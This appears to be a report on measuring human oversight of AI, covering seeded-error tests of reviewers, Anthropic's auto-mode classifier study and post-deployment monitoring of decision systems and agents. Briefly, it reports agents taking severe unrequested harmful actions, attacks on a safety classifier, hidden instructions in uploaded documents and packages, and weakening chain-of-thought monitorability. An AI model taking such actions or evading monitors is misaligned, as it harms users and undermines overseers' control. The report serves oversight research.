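Team C in the table below is as skilled as Team A but overrides a recommendation only when the evidence against it is overwhelming. The last row assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation always fixes the error and that overriding a correct one always creates an error.

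| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Sound recommendations wrongly changed | 990 (2%) | 1,188 (2.4%) | 41 (0.08%) |
| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Skill (d′) | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Caution (c) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Wrong decisions after review (500 without review) | 1,190 | 1,588 | 441 |

Only Team C reduces the number of wrong decisions, and it has by far the lowest override rate. Its catch rate is as low as Team B's. To catch more errors, Team B needs better information, training or more time. Team C can already tell good recommendations from bad ones, so a manager could ask it to object even when it is less certain.

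Whether a reviewer should object sooner depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, the threshold is the number of sound outputs per wrong one, multiplied by the harm from a false alarm and divided by the harm from a missed error. If a benefits system makes 99 sound recommendations for each wrong one and the two mistakes are equally harmful, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a sound one. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about ten.

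Counting each missed error as ten false alarms changes the ranking of the teams. The harm is then 5,000 units with no review, 2,990 with Team A, 4,041 with Team C and 5,188 with Team B, so claimants would still be better off with no review than with Team B.

A new screen design can also change people's caution without changing their accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of accuracy and agreement with the AI miss this. It reports that when the system helped people examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, they kept roughly the same threshold as they had without AI. An office that redesigns its screens should therefore measure both rates before and after the change.

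A small test can produce a catch rate of exactly 0% or 100%, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number caught and one to the number of faults, so a reviewer who caught ten out of ten would score 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The false alarm rate gets the same correction. d′ is best used as a supplement to the catch and false alarm rates, because most managers will find "they miss four in ten" easier to understand.

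### How to run a seeded-error test

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for about two decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those who caught more of the projected threats also did better with the real ones. But screeners as a group caught a higher share of the projected threats, so a 90% score on projected threats does not mean a screener would find 90% of real ones.

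The ICO's *Human review* suggests a similar test for automated decisions, which it calls "mystery shopping". An organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The benefits office could build such a test in five steps.

**The choice of faults** largely determines the result. The office could collect errors from successful appeals, complaints and earlier spot checks, and ask two experts to confirm independently that each recommendation is wrong. Since a fifth of the office's errors are wrong refusals, a test with 200 faults should have 40 wrong refusals and 160 wrong grants. The faults also need to be about as hard to spot as real ones. When Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults in computer code, participants fixed 8% of those in one task and 75% of those in another, so a tester could get a high or low score by choosing the tasks.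 Errors from appeals may be unusually easy to spot, since a claimant has already noticed them, so the office should include some that were found only when experts re-examined the case.

**Hiding the faults** is difficult. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images, and 34% of the images had a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Reviewers might recognize a seeded benefits claim by an out-of-sequence number or a letter with the wrong date format. The office can ask a few colleagues outside the test to pick out the seeded claims, and rework those claims if the colleagues do better than chance. Reviewers should know that tests take place, as screeners do, but not when or in which files.

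The faults should also be spread thinly, because people are worse at finding rare errors. If the office adds 200 faults over a month, the share of wrong recommendations rises only from 1% to 1.4%. If it adds them all on one day, reviewers will see several times as many errors as usual and probably become more alert.

**Preventing harm** means no seeded decision may reach a claimant. The office could use copies of closed claims with the identities changed, and have the software hold back any letter or payment for them, whatever the reviewer decides. It should try out this block before the test begins. If it uses live claims instead, someone has to restore the correct recommendation and have the claim reviewed again. Similarly, when an airport screener reports a projected threat image, the system reveals that it was a test and the screener examines the bag again without the image.

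**Measuring false alarms** also requires sound recommendations. Planting them is inefficient, because measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000. The office can instead have experts decide a random 300 of the month's 1,290 overridden claims afresh, without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided. If the AI was right in 230 of the 300, about 989 of all the overrides were false alarms, which is 2% of the 49,500 sound recommendations. Airports often can't do this calculation. The system that Buser and colleagues studied did not separate false alarms from bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

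**Calculating the margin of error** comes last. If reviewers catch 120 of the 200 faults, the catch rate is 60%. The approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the catch rate and n the number of faults. This gives 60% plus or minus about 7 points, or 53% to 67%. If the seeded faults resemble the real ones, somewhere between 165 and 235 of the month's 500 errors get past the reviewers. With only 50 faults the margin would be about 14 points, while a margin of 3 points would require roughly 1,000.

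The margin of error is wider for any part of the test than for the whole. If reviewers caught 32 of the 40 wrong refusals and 88 of the 160 wrong grants, the catch rate would be 80% for refusals, plus or minus 12 points, and 55% for grants. The office should still report the two rates separately, because an average could hide a serious weakness in catching one type of error. If the results vary greatly between reviewers, the formula also gives an overall margin that is too small.

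Twenty faults per reviewer are far too few to rank individuals, since each score would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. In the airport data, scores needed about 100 projected threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups, as long as the average catch rate stayed below 90%. For decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which required 214 threats per screener on average. The number required rose over the four years as catch rates approached the maximum and screeners' scores became harder to tell apart. When that happens, Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images.

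At three minutes per claim, reviewers can check 200 seeded claims in only ten hours, although preparing the claims will take much longer. Langer and colleagues point out that empirical tests need people with research skills, that results may not carry over to other settings, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the tests. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the checklist does not give a clear answer. But a checklist cannot measure the catch rate, so the benefits office will need the test anyway.

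### Why people miss errors even when they check

Dissanayake and colleagues (October 2026) had 36 participants each use a coding agent for six short programming tasks, two of which contained a hidden, or "silent", defect. The researchers recorded how participants checked the agent's work and how confident they felt. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 defects. Although the researchers had warned them in the instructions that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures (79%).

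Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of these the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 tasks, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not.

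A benefits office might conclude that its reviewers need to know which mistakes to look for, and that it should test them rather than ask how sure they feel. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the improvement is still a good reason to show reviewers what they missed.

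A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence at most. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they put in less effort for that reason.

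More time for research does not always help either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. They told participants that an AI was usually, but not always, right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly, and these covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after a conversation with the AI. They got 71% right, slightly less than the AI alone. In the second, 106 people saw the AI's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. They got 73% or 74% right, depending on whether they received AI-written suggestions for their research. Ten other people, who never saw the AI's answers,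 got 73% right.

These experiments used models that are now old, and most participants were not experts in the subjects. A benefits reviewer who knows the rules should do better. But the results cast doubt on the common assumption that people will correct an AI if they have enough time and a search engine.

Changing when people see the AI's answer, or what they see with it, may help. In the first experiment, some participants read arguments for both possible answers, and they did better on the questions that the AI got wrong, though not overall. Green cites studies in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice.

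*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and has a person and an AI judge each case independently, with a second person to settle disagreements. If people are right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a and their mistakes are unrelated, the arrangement is right with probability

pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

If an AI and a reviewer are each right 80% of the time, their combined decisions are right almost 90% of the time. But the benefits office's AI is right 99% of the time. For a simple choice between granting and refusing, its reviewers would have to be right at least 91% of the time on their own for the combined result to be no worse than the AI's. They would also have to decide every claim from the beginning, which takes longer than checking a recommendation.

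### Green's case against oversight policies

Green reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, Green argues that the policies share two flaws. Most research suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials and the public believe that someone will catch the mistakes.

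One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that such a tool is useful only if it changes some decisions, and that it then needs to be reliable in its own right.

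Green also objects that oversight shifts blame onto frontline staff. After a false face-recognition match led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed the investigators, despite having acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose to use the system had far more control over the risk than the detective who received the match.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review. If the algorithm is too unreliable to use without constant overrides, agencies should improve it or stop using it.

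People can sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the errors made by a child welfare tool, and says that how much oversight can improve is an open empirical question. The airport results show that trained people can find rare threats when they work in short shifts and get regular feedback, although those screeners examine the bags themselves and do not start from a machine's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues argue for asking what makes oversight effective, and their four conditions explain many of the failures that Green describes. For instance, a detective who gets a confident match but no information about its error rate lacks the knowledge to judge it.

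Gaube and colleagues regard human oversight as a possible safeguard but accept that it may be beyond human ability in some situations. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

Green's stronger argument is that an agency that relies on human oversight to justify using a risky system should have to show that the oversight works. A seeded-error test is a practical way to do so. If the benefits office learns that its reviewers miss 40% of errors, it can no longer present them as a sufficient safeguard. The test does not settle who is to blame when something goes wrong, and Green thinks that oversight policies would make agency leaders less accountable even if reviewers were reliable. But a written test result makes it harder for those leaders to claim that they didn't know what the reviewers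 were missing.

### Anthropic's test of people and an automated check

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a large seeded-error test and drew the different conclusion that an automated check should take over most approvals. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user's permission before many actions. In the new auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Anthropic suspected that many were clicking without reading, but the approval rate alone is not enough to establish this, since most requests were probably safe.

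The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed. Testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

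| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's performance stayed the same. EU rules limit a similar decline among airport screeners by allowing them to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. However, researchers know little about how quickly screeners' performance declines.

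The sample is large enough that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a real database. The automated check may also have had an advantage if Anthropic had designed it to block the kinds of dangerous commands used in the test.

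The most important gap is that Anthropic published no matching false alarm rates. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. One customer found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified. Without false alarm rates, nobody can calculate d′ for the testers or the automated check. The experiment is strong evidence that people who approve a long series of requests miss most dangerous ones, but weaker evidence about how well the automated check works.

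### The dispute over replacing human approval

Anthropic supports its decision with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comes closer to measuring harm than the experiment does. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the severity of the harm. Anthropic also had the safety organisation Apollo Research attack the automated check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

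In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) largely accepts the case against constant approvals, agreeing that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks. One worry is a malicious software package whose instructions look like a routine part of running tests. Willison would prefer to limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a missed attack does less damage.

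Different people tend to miss different things, but an attacker who finds a command that an automated check wrongly allows may be able to use it against everyone who relies on that check. A high average catch rate is therefore less reassuring when someone is looking for commands that the check misses.

Human review can be combined with an automated check that selects what people see. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and the check stops nine of the ten. If it also stops 1% of the harmless commands, a person who reviews everything it stops has to look at about 109 commands instead of 10,000, and about one in 12 is dangerous. If it stops 10% of the harmless commands, the person has to review about 1,000, of which only about one in 112 is dangerous, and would probably start approving them without careful review again.

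People may also be more useful when reviewing plans than when approving individual actions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. These figures measure how often users overrode the agent, not how often they caught errors, and users may reject a plan simply because they have changed their minds. But the gap suggests that they read plans more attentively. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

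An automated check might not do as well with the benefits office's claims, because a wrong refusal may depend on one letter among 40 pages of documents, whereas a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text. Before replacing any reviewers, the office could run the check on the same 200 seeded errors and on a large sample of sound recommendations. It should also compare which errors the check and the reviewers miss. If reviewers catch most of the errors that the check misses, the office has a good reason to keep both.

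## Setting up monitoring after deployment

A seeded-error test measures how well reviewers catch errors, but the number of wrong decisions also depends on how often the AI makes them. If the AI's error rate rose from 1% to 2%, reviewers who stop 60% of errors would let through 400 a month instead of 200, and their test results would stay the same. To notice the change, the benefits office has to keep measuring the AI's error rate while the AI is in use.

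### NIST's survey of the field

Rao and colleagues give the broadest account of the problems organisations face when they try to monitor AI after deployment. In April and May 2025 they held a workshop for 33 people from US federal agencies, another for 26 outside experts, and a third for 157 people through NIST's AI consortium. They sorted the participants' comments, and excerpts from the 87 papers, into six categories of monitoring.

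| Category | What it asks | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of recommendations that are wrong |
| Operational | Is the service consistently available? | Hours in which the AI could not process claims |
| Human factors | How well do people and the system work together? | Whether reviewers understand the AI's reasons |
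| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Uploaded documents with hidden instructions to the AI |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Refusals sent without the required review |
| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect society? | Whether people in need stop applying |

Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, while the papers covered security more. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

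Many of the problems are basic. Participants often did not know what to measure, had no trusted standard to follow and lacked correct answers to compare outputs with. They had trouble setting baselines and detecting drift. Some couldn't collect logs from the separate systems involved, or find qualified staff. Others mentioned cost and pressure to release products quickly. The workshops show that practitioners run into these problems, but not how common each one is, and Rao and colleagues did not test any solutions. An office that wants to build a monitor has to work out most of the details itself.

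### Choosing what to measure

*AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that most monitoring concentrates on technical measures and neglects fairness, privacy and the effect on the business. Some technical measures, such as response times, are tempting to monitor because software records them automatically. The paper's own framework, based partly on workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, starts from the benefit the system is supposed to bring. Before building anything, the organisation chooses how to measure that benefit and which safety and legal limits must hold.

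If the benefits office wanted to pay people sooner without making more wrong decisions, it would track the days from claim to payment and the share of final decisions that are seriously wrong. It should also track the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong. If final decisions get worse but the recommendations do not, the problem is probably in the review.

Participants in the NIST workshops also raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, if the office judged its managers by the number of successful appeals, the managers could lower that number by making it harder to appeal.

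### When the correct answer comes late or never

To calculate an error rate, the office needs to know what the right decisions were. Appeals provide some of this information without extra work, but it arrives late and is incomplete. Suppose that 40 people a month receive a wrong refusal, and that ten of them appeal and win about five months later. The other 30 may not realise that the decision was wrong, or may be too ill or too busy to challenge it. Appeals also miss nearly all wrong grants, which make up 80% of the AI's mistakes, because hardly anyone appeals against them.

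The number of appeals can also change for reasons unrelated to the AI. If a local advice centre closes, fewer people will appeal, and the AI will seem to have improved. The office should count each successful appeal under the month of the original decision. It should treat the latest months as incomplete, because they look better than they were while most of their appeals are undecided.

Reviewers' corrections are no substitute, because they include only the errors that reviewers noticed. If reviewers became less careful, they would make fewer corrections, and the AI would again seem to have improved.

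A better method is to draw a random sample of claims every month and have experts decide them again without seeing the AI's recommendation. This works because the benefit rules determine the right answer and the experts can usually find the facts in the file. They may need to call some refused claimants, in case a document that would have changed the decision never reached the office.

In other fields, nobody can find out afterwards whether a decision was right. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank could approve a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse and see which applicants repay, but it would lose money on some of them. An employer has the same problem with rejected job applicants.

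### How many claims to check

The number of claims the experts must check depends mainly on how small a change the office wants to detect. For a comparison between two periods, the approximate number in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if nothing has changed, the test will still report a change one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real change of this size four times out of five.

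For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 claims in each period. Smaller changes take far more work:

| Rise in the error rate | Claims to check in each period | Expert time at ten minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 3% | 760 | 130 hours |
| From 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 390 hours |
| From 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 1,290 hours |

The ten reviewers have only 1,300 hours a month between them, so the office can't expect to detect a rise to 1.5% within a month. Detecting even a doubling requires checking 2,300 claims, which would take the experts almost five months at 500 claims a month. An AI that makes 500 extra errors a month would make about 2,300 extra errors in that time.

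A large check at the start means the office can check fewer claims later. If it knows that the normal rate is almost exactly 1%, it needs to check only about 980 claims in each later period to detect a doubling.

An overall sample gives little information about small groups. If people under 25 make a tenth of the claims, a random sample of 2,300 will contain only about 230 of theirs. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% in this group alone, the experts would have to check 2,300 of its claims in each period. The office could sample a larger share of the group's claims and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate. It should also expect more false alarms as it adds groups. With 20 separate tests in each period, about one will show a change even when nothing has changed.

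### Baselines, thresholds and responses

The office should measure its baseline error rate on real claims, because the provider may have tested the AI on easier ones. Suppose the experts check 2,300 claims soon after the AI goes into use and find 23 serious errors, a rate of 1%. The office should compare each later period with that baseline. If it compared each period only with the one before, the rate could rise by 0.2 percentage points at a time and double after five periods without triggering an alert.

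In a later period of 2,300 claims, 39 or more errors would be a statistically significant rise. But the threshold for action should also depend on what the action costs. Looking for a pattern in the errors is cheap enough to do on weaker evidence, whereas switching off the AI would delay thousands of payments. The office might therefore set three thresholds:

| Errors in 2,300 checked claims | Who acts | What they do |
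|---|---|---|
| 30 to 38 | An analyst | Looks for a common cause within a week |
| 39 to 59 | The operations manager | Contacts the provider that day and sends the affected kinds of claim for full review |
| 60 or more | The head of the office | Suspends the AI and starts the plan for deciding claims without it |

If the true rate is still 1%, the count will reach 30 in about one period in 11, which is acceptable when a false alarm takes an analyst only a few hours. Jönsson and colleagues treat such thresholds as provisional, because an organisation learns what a system is worth only by using it. The office could revise them after a few periods, but it should record the reason for each change, or a manager could raise a threshold to suppress an awkward alert.

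For some failures, someone should act on the first case instead of waiting for the number of cases to reach a threshold. One example is the AI putting one claimant's medical records in another claimant's letter.

Participants in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what to do once a monitor found something unusual. A table like this one addresses that problem, provided each person named in it has a deputy and the authority to take their assigned step.

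### Drift in claims, rules and models

Checking decisions is slow and expensive, so organisations also watch for drift in the inputs. They need no correct answers for this, and the office can use all 50,000 claims instead of a sample. One common statistic is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how a population divides into groups at two times:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i during the baseline period, qᵢ is the share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all groups. The index is zero if every share is unchanged. Analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as stable and a value above 0.25 as a large change, but these limits are conventions.

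Suppose the share of claimants who are employed falls from 60% to 50%, the self-employed share rises from 10% to 20%, and the other 30% have no earnings in either period.

| Group | Baseline | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
| Self-employed | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| No earnings | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.087 |

The population counts as stable by the usual convention. But if the AI gets 5.5% of self-employed claims wrong and only 0.5% of the others, its overall error rate has risen from 1% to 1.5%, which means 250 more errors a month.

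A high index can also be harmless. If the share of claims made online rises from 50% to 80%, the index is 0.42, but this is not a problem if the AI handles online and paper claims equally well. The index is most useful for deciding which claims the experts should check next.

The index can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, which statisticians call concept drift. Suppose people with more than €10,000 in savings do not qualify for the benefit, and parliament raises the limit to €16,000 from 1 April. The claims in April look like the claims in March, so the index stays near zero. But if nobody updates the AI, it will wrongly recommend refusing people with €12,000. The office can avoid this failure by keeping a calendar of rule changes and testing the AI before each one. For changes that nobody announces, such as a new kind of forged payslip, the office depends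 on the experts' checks.

The AI itself can also change. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases. The office could keep 500 old claims with known answers and run them through every new version before adopting it. Since the claims stay the same, a lower score suggests that the new version is worse. But the same version can give different answers on different runs, so the office should run both the old and new versions several times.

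### Monitoring language models

Unlike a benefit claim, a conversation with a chatbot often has no right answer, and a large provider may handle millions of conversations a day. People cannot read them all, and running a powerful model on every one would be expensive. Providers therefore use layers of classifiers, in which a cheap one screens everything and more expensive ones examine what it flags.

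Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful. The first layer flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest, or about 10,100 conversations. The second layer keeps 90% of the harmful ones it receives and 2% of the others, which leaves about 285 for people to read. Roughly three in ten of those are harmful, compared with one in 106 after the first layer alone. But the two layers together catch only about 86 of the 100 harmful conversations, because the second layer receives only what the first one flagged.

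OpenAI similarly monitors the agents that its own staff use. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal calculations. The next layers are, in order, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it further, an automated investigation and a response by people. A company that only rents access to a model usually can't use activation probes, because it has no access to the internal calculations.

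Classifiers are built to detect problems that someone has already thought of. If the provider also stores conversations, it can search them for problems discovered later. Staff can also connect conversations that look harmless separately, as when someone splits a forbidden task into small requests. But storing conversations is risky, because they may contain medical details or business secrets. Rao and colleagues note that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent a provider from sharing such records.

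Privacy-preserving summaries protect users' privacy but give analysts less detail. For example, Anthropic's tool Clio uses a model to summarise conversations and sort them into groups, so that analysts can read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. An analyst might learn that many people ask a chatbot how to appeal against a benefit decision, but the summary would not show whether the answers were right. A fault that affected a dozen people could go unnoticed in a larger group. Clio's developers, whom Rao and colleagues quote, describe this trade-off between privacy and detail. They also accept that the tool can't establish for certain what a user intended.

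Asking users directly has its own bias. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

### Monitoring an agent's actions

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, for example by deleting a file or opening the wrong record. Its monitor therefore has to track the agent's actions and, ideally, block harmful ones before they take effect.

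The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the UK government, published its *Technical primer* on 2 December 2026. The primer defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Good monitoring should detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. AISI cautions that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

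Using one language model to monitor another is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a task), or both. The chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but only if the plan appears in the text. Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make agents monitorable while testing new models before release. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

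This is a good reason not to rely on the chain of thought alone. Suppose the benefits office lets an agent write to claimants and ask for missing documents. Simple rules could block it from opening any record unrelated to the claim, or from writing to an address that isn't on file. Those rules would work just as well if the agent's reasoning became unreadable. A second model could judge questions that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether the claimant has already sent the document.

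Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs to keep an agent easy to monitor. Those who made the prediction call this a "monitorability tax".

In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give advice on the most capable agents. The two voluntary practices on detection are to monitor for unexpected activity and to validate and secure the monitors. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers.

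### What the provider and the deployer can see

Neither the provider nor the deployer can monitor everything alone.

| Subject | What the provider can usually see | What the deployer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Every change to it, and its internal calculations | What the provider announces, and the outputs |
| Its use | Patterns across customers, if it hosts the system and the contracts allow it | Its own cases, with the documents and the changes that staff made |
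| The consequences | What customers report | Complaints, appeals and payments |

Suppose the AI misreads hyphenated surnames and fails to find some claimants' earlier records. Each of 20 benefits offices sees two or three such cases a month and treats them as isolated mistakes. The provider could recognise a pattern in 50 cases, but it only learns that the decisions were wrong if the offices report them. If the provider changes the model without telling the offices, an office may spend weeks looking for the cause of any new errors among its own staff and claims.

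The contract should cover both problems. The office could require the provider to give notice of every new version, describe what has changed and warn the office when other customers report a serious fault. In return, the office could send the provider a monthly count of confirmed errors by type, with personal details removed.

Some uses of AI are invisible to the developer, the deployer or both. Workshop participants pointed out that employees may use AI through personal accounts, which their employer can't see. If a deployer runs a downloadable open-weight model on its own computers, the developer receives no information about how the model is used and can't withdraw it, so the deployer has to do all the monitoring.

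### What Article 72 requires

The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the AI still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the AI interacts with other AI systems.

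The provider must collect data "actively", so one that merely waits for complaints would not comply. But the data may come from deployers, and Article 72 doesn't specify how the provider should get it. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. Law-enforcement deployers do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

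The monitoring system must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced that duty with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Until then, providers must draft their plans without being sure what the Commission will expect. Makers of products, such as medical devices, that already need a monitoring plan under certain EU safety laws can add the AI elements to that plan if the protection is equivalent. Some financial institutions have the same option.

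Article 72 does not specify an error rate, a sample size or how often to measure, so a provider could write a compliant-looking plan that would take years to detect a doubling of errors. Reviewers should ask how large a change such a plan could detect, and how soon.

### Medical devices

Medical devices have had rules on monitoring after sale for much longer than AI systems in general, but US practice for AI devices is still unsettled. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on managing these devices over their whole life. The FDA warned that performance may degrade over time and advised that, in general, "manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and even the final version will not be legally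 binding. The FDA had made finishing the guidance a priority for the following 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

The FDA is still collecting views on how to monitor AI-enabled devices, including on performance measures, data sources, and the triggers and responses that a monitoring plan should contain (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*). In August 2026 it also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments on monitoring them after sale (FDA, 2026).

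A more settled route for updating AI devices is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and the performance the device must achieve after them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided that the device remains safe and effective (Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). This could shorten the time between finding drift and correcting it. For example, if a hospital buys a new type of scanner and the AI reads its images less well, the manufacturer could retrain the AI without a new submission if its plan covers that retraining.

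According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, industry groups argue that the FDA needs no separate monitoring rules for AI because manufacturers must already collect feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements. The groups have an interest in avoiding new duties, but their argument has some merit because manufacturers already have staff and procedures for this work.

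Complaints are a poor way to find some of the most serious errors, however. If an AI misses a tumour on a breast scan, neither the patient nor the doctor has any reason to complain at the time. The cancer may come to light a year or more later, perhaps at another hospital. To count such errors, the manufacturer needs records of later diagnoses, which the hospitals hold.

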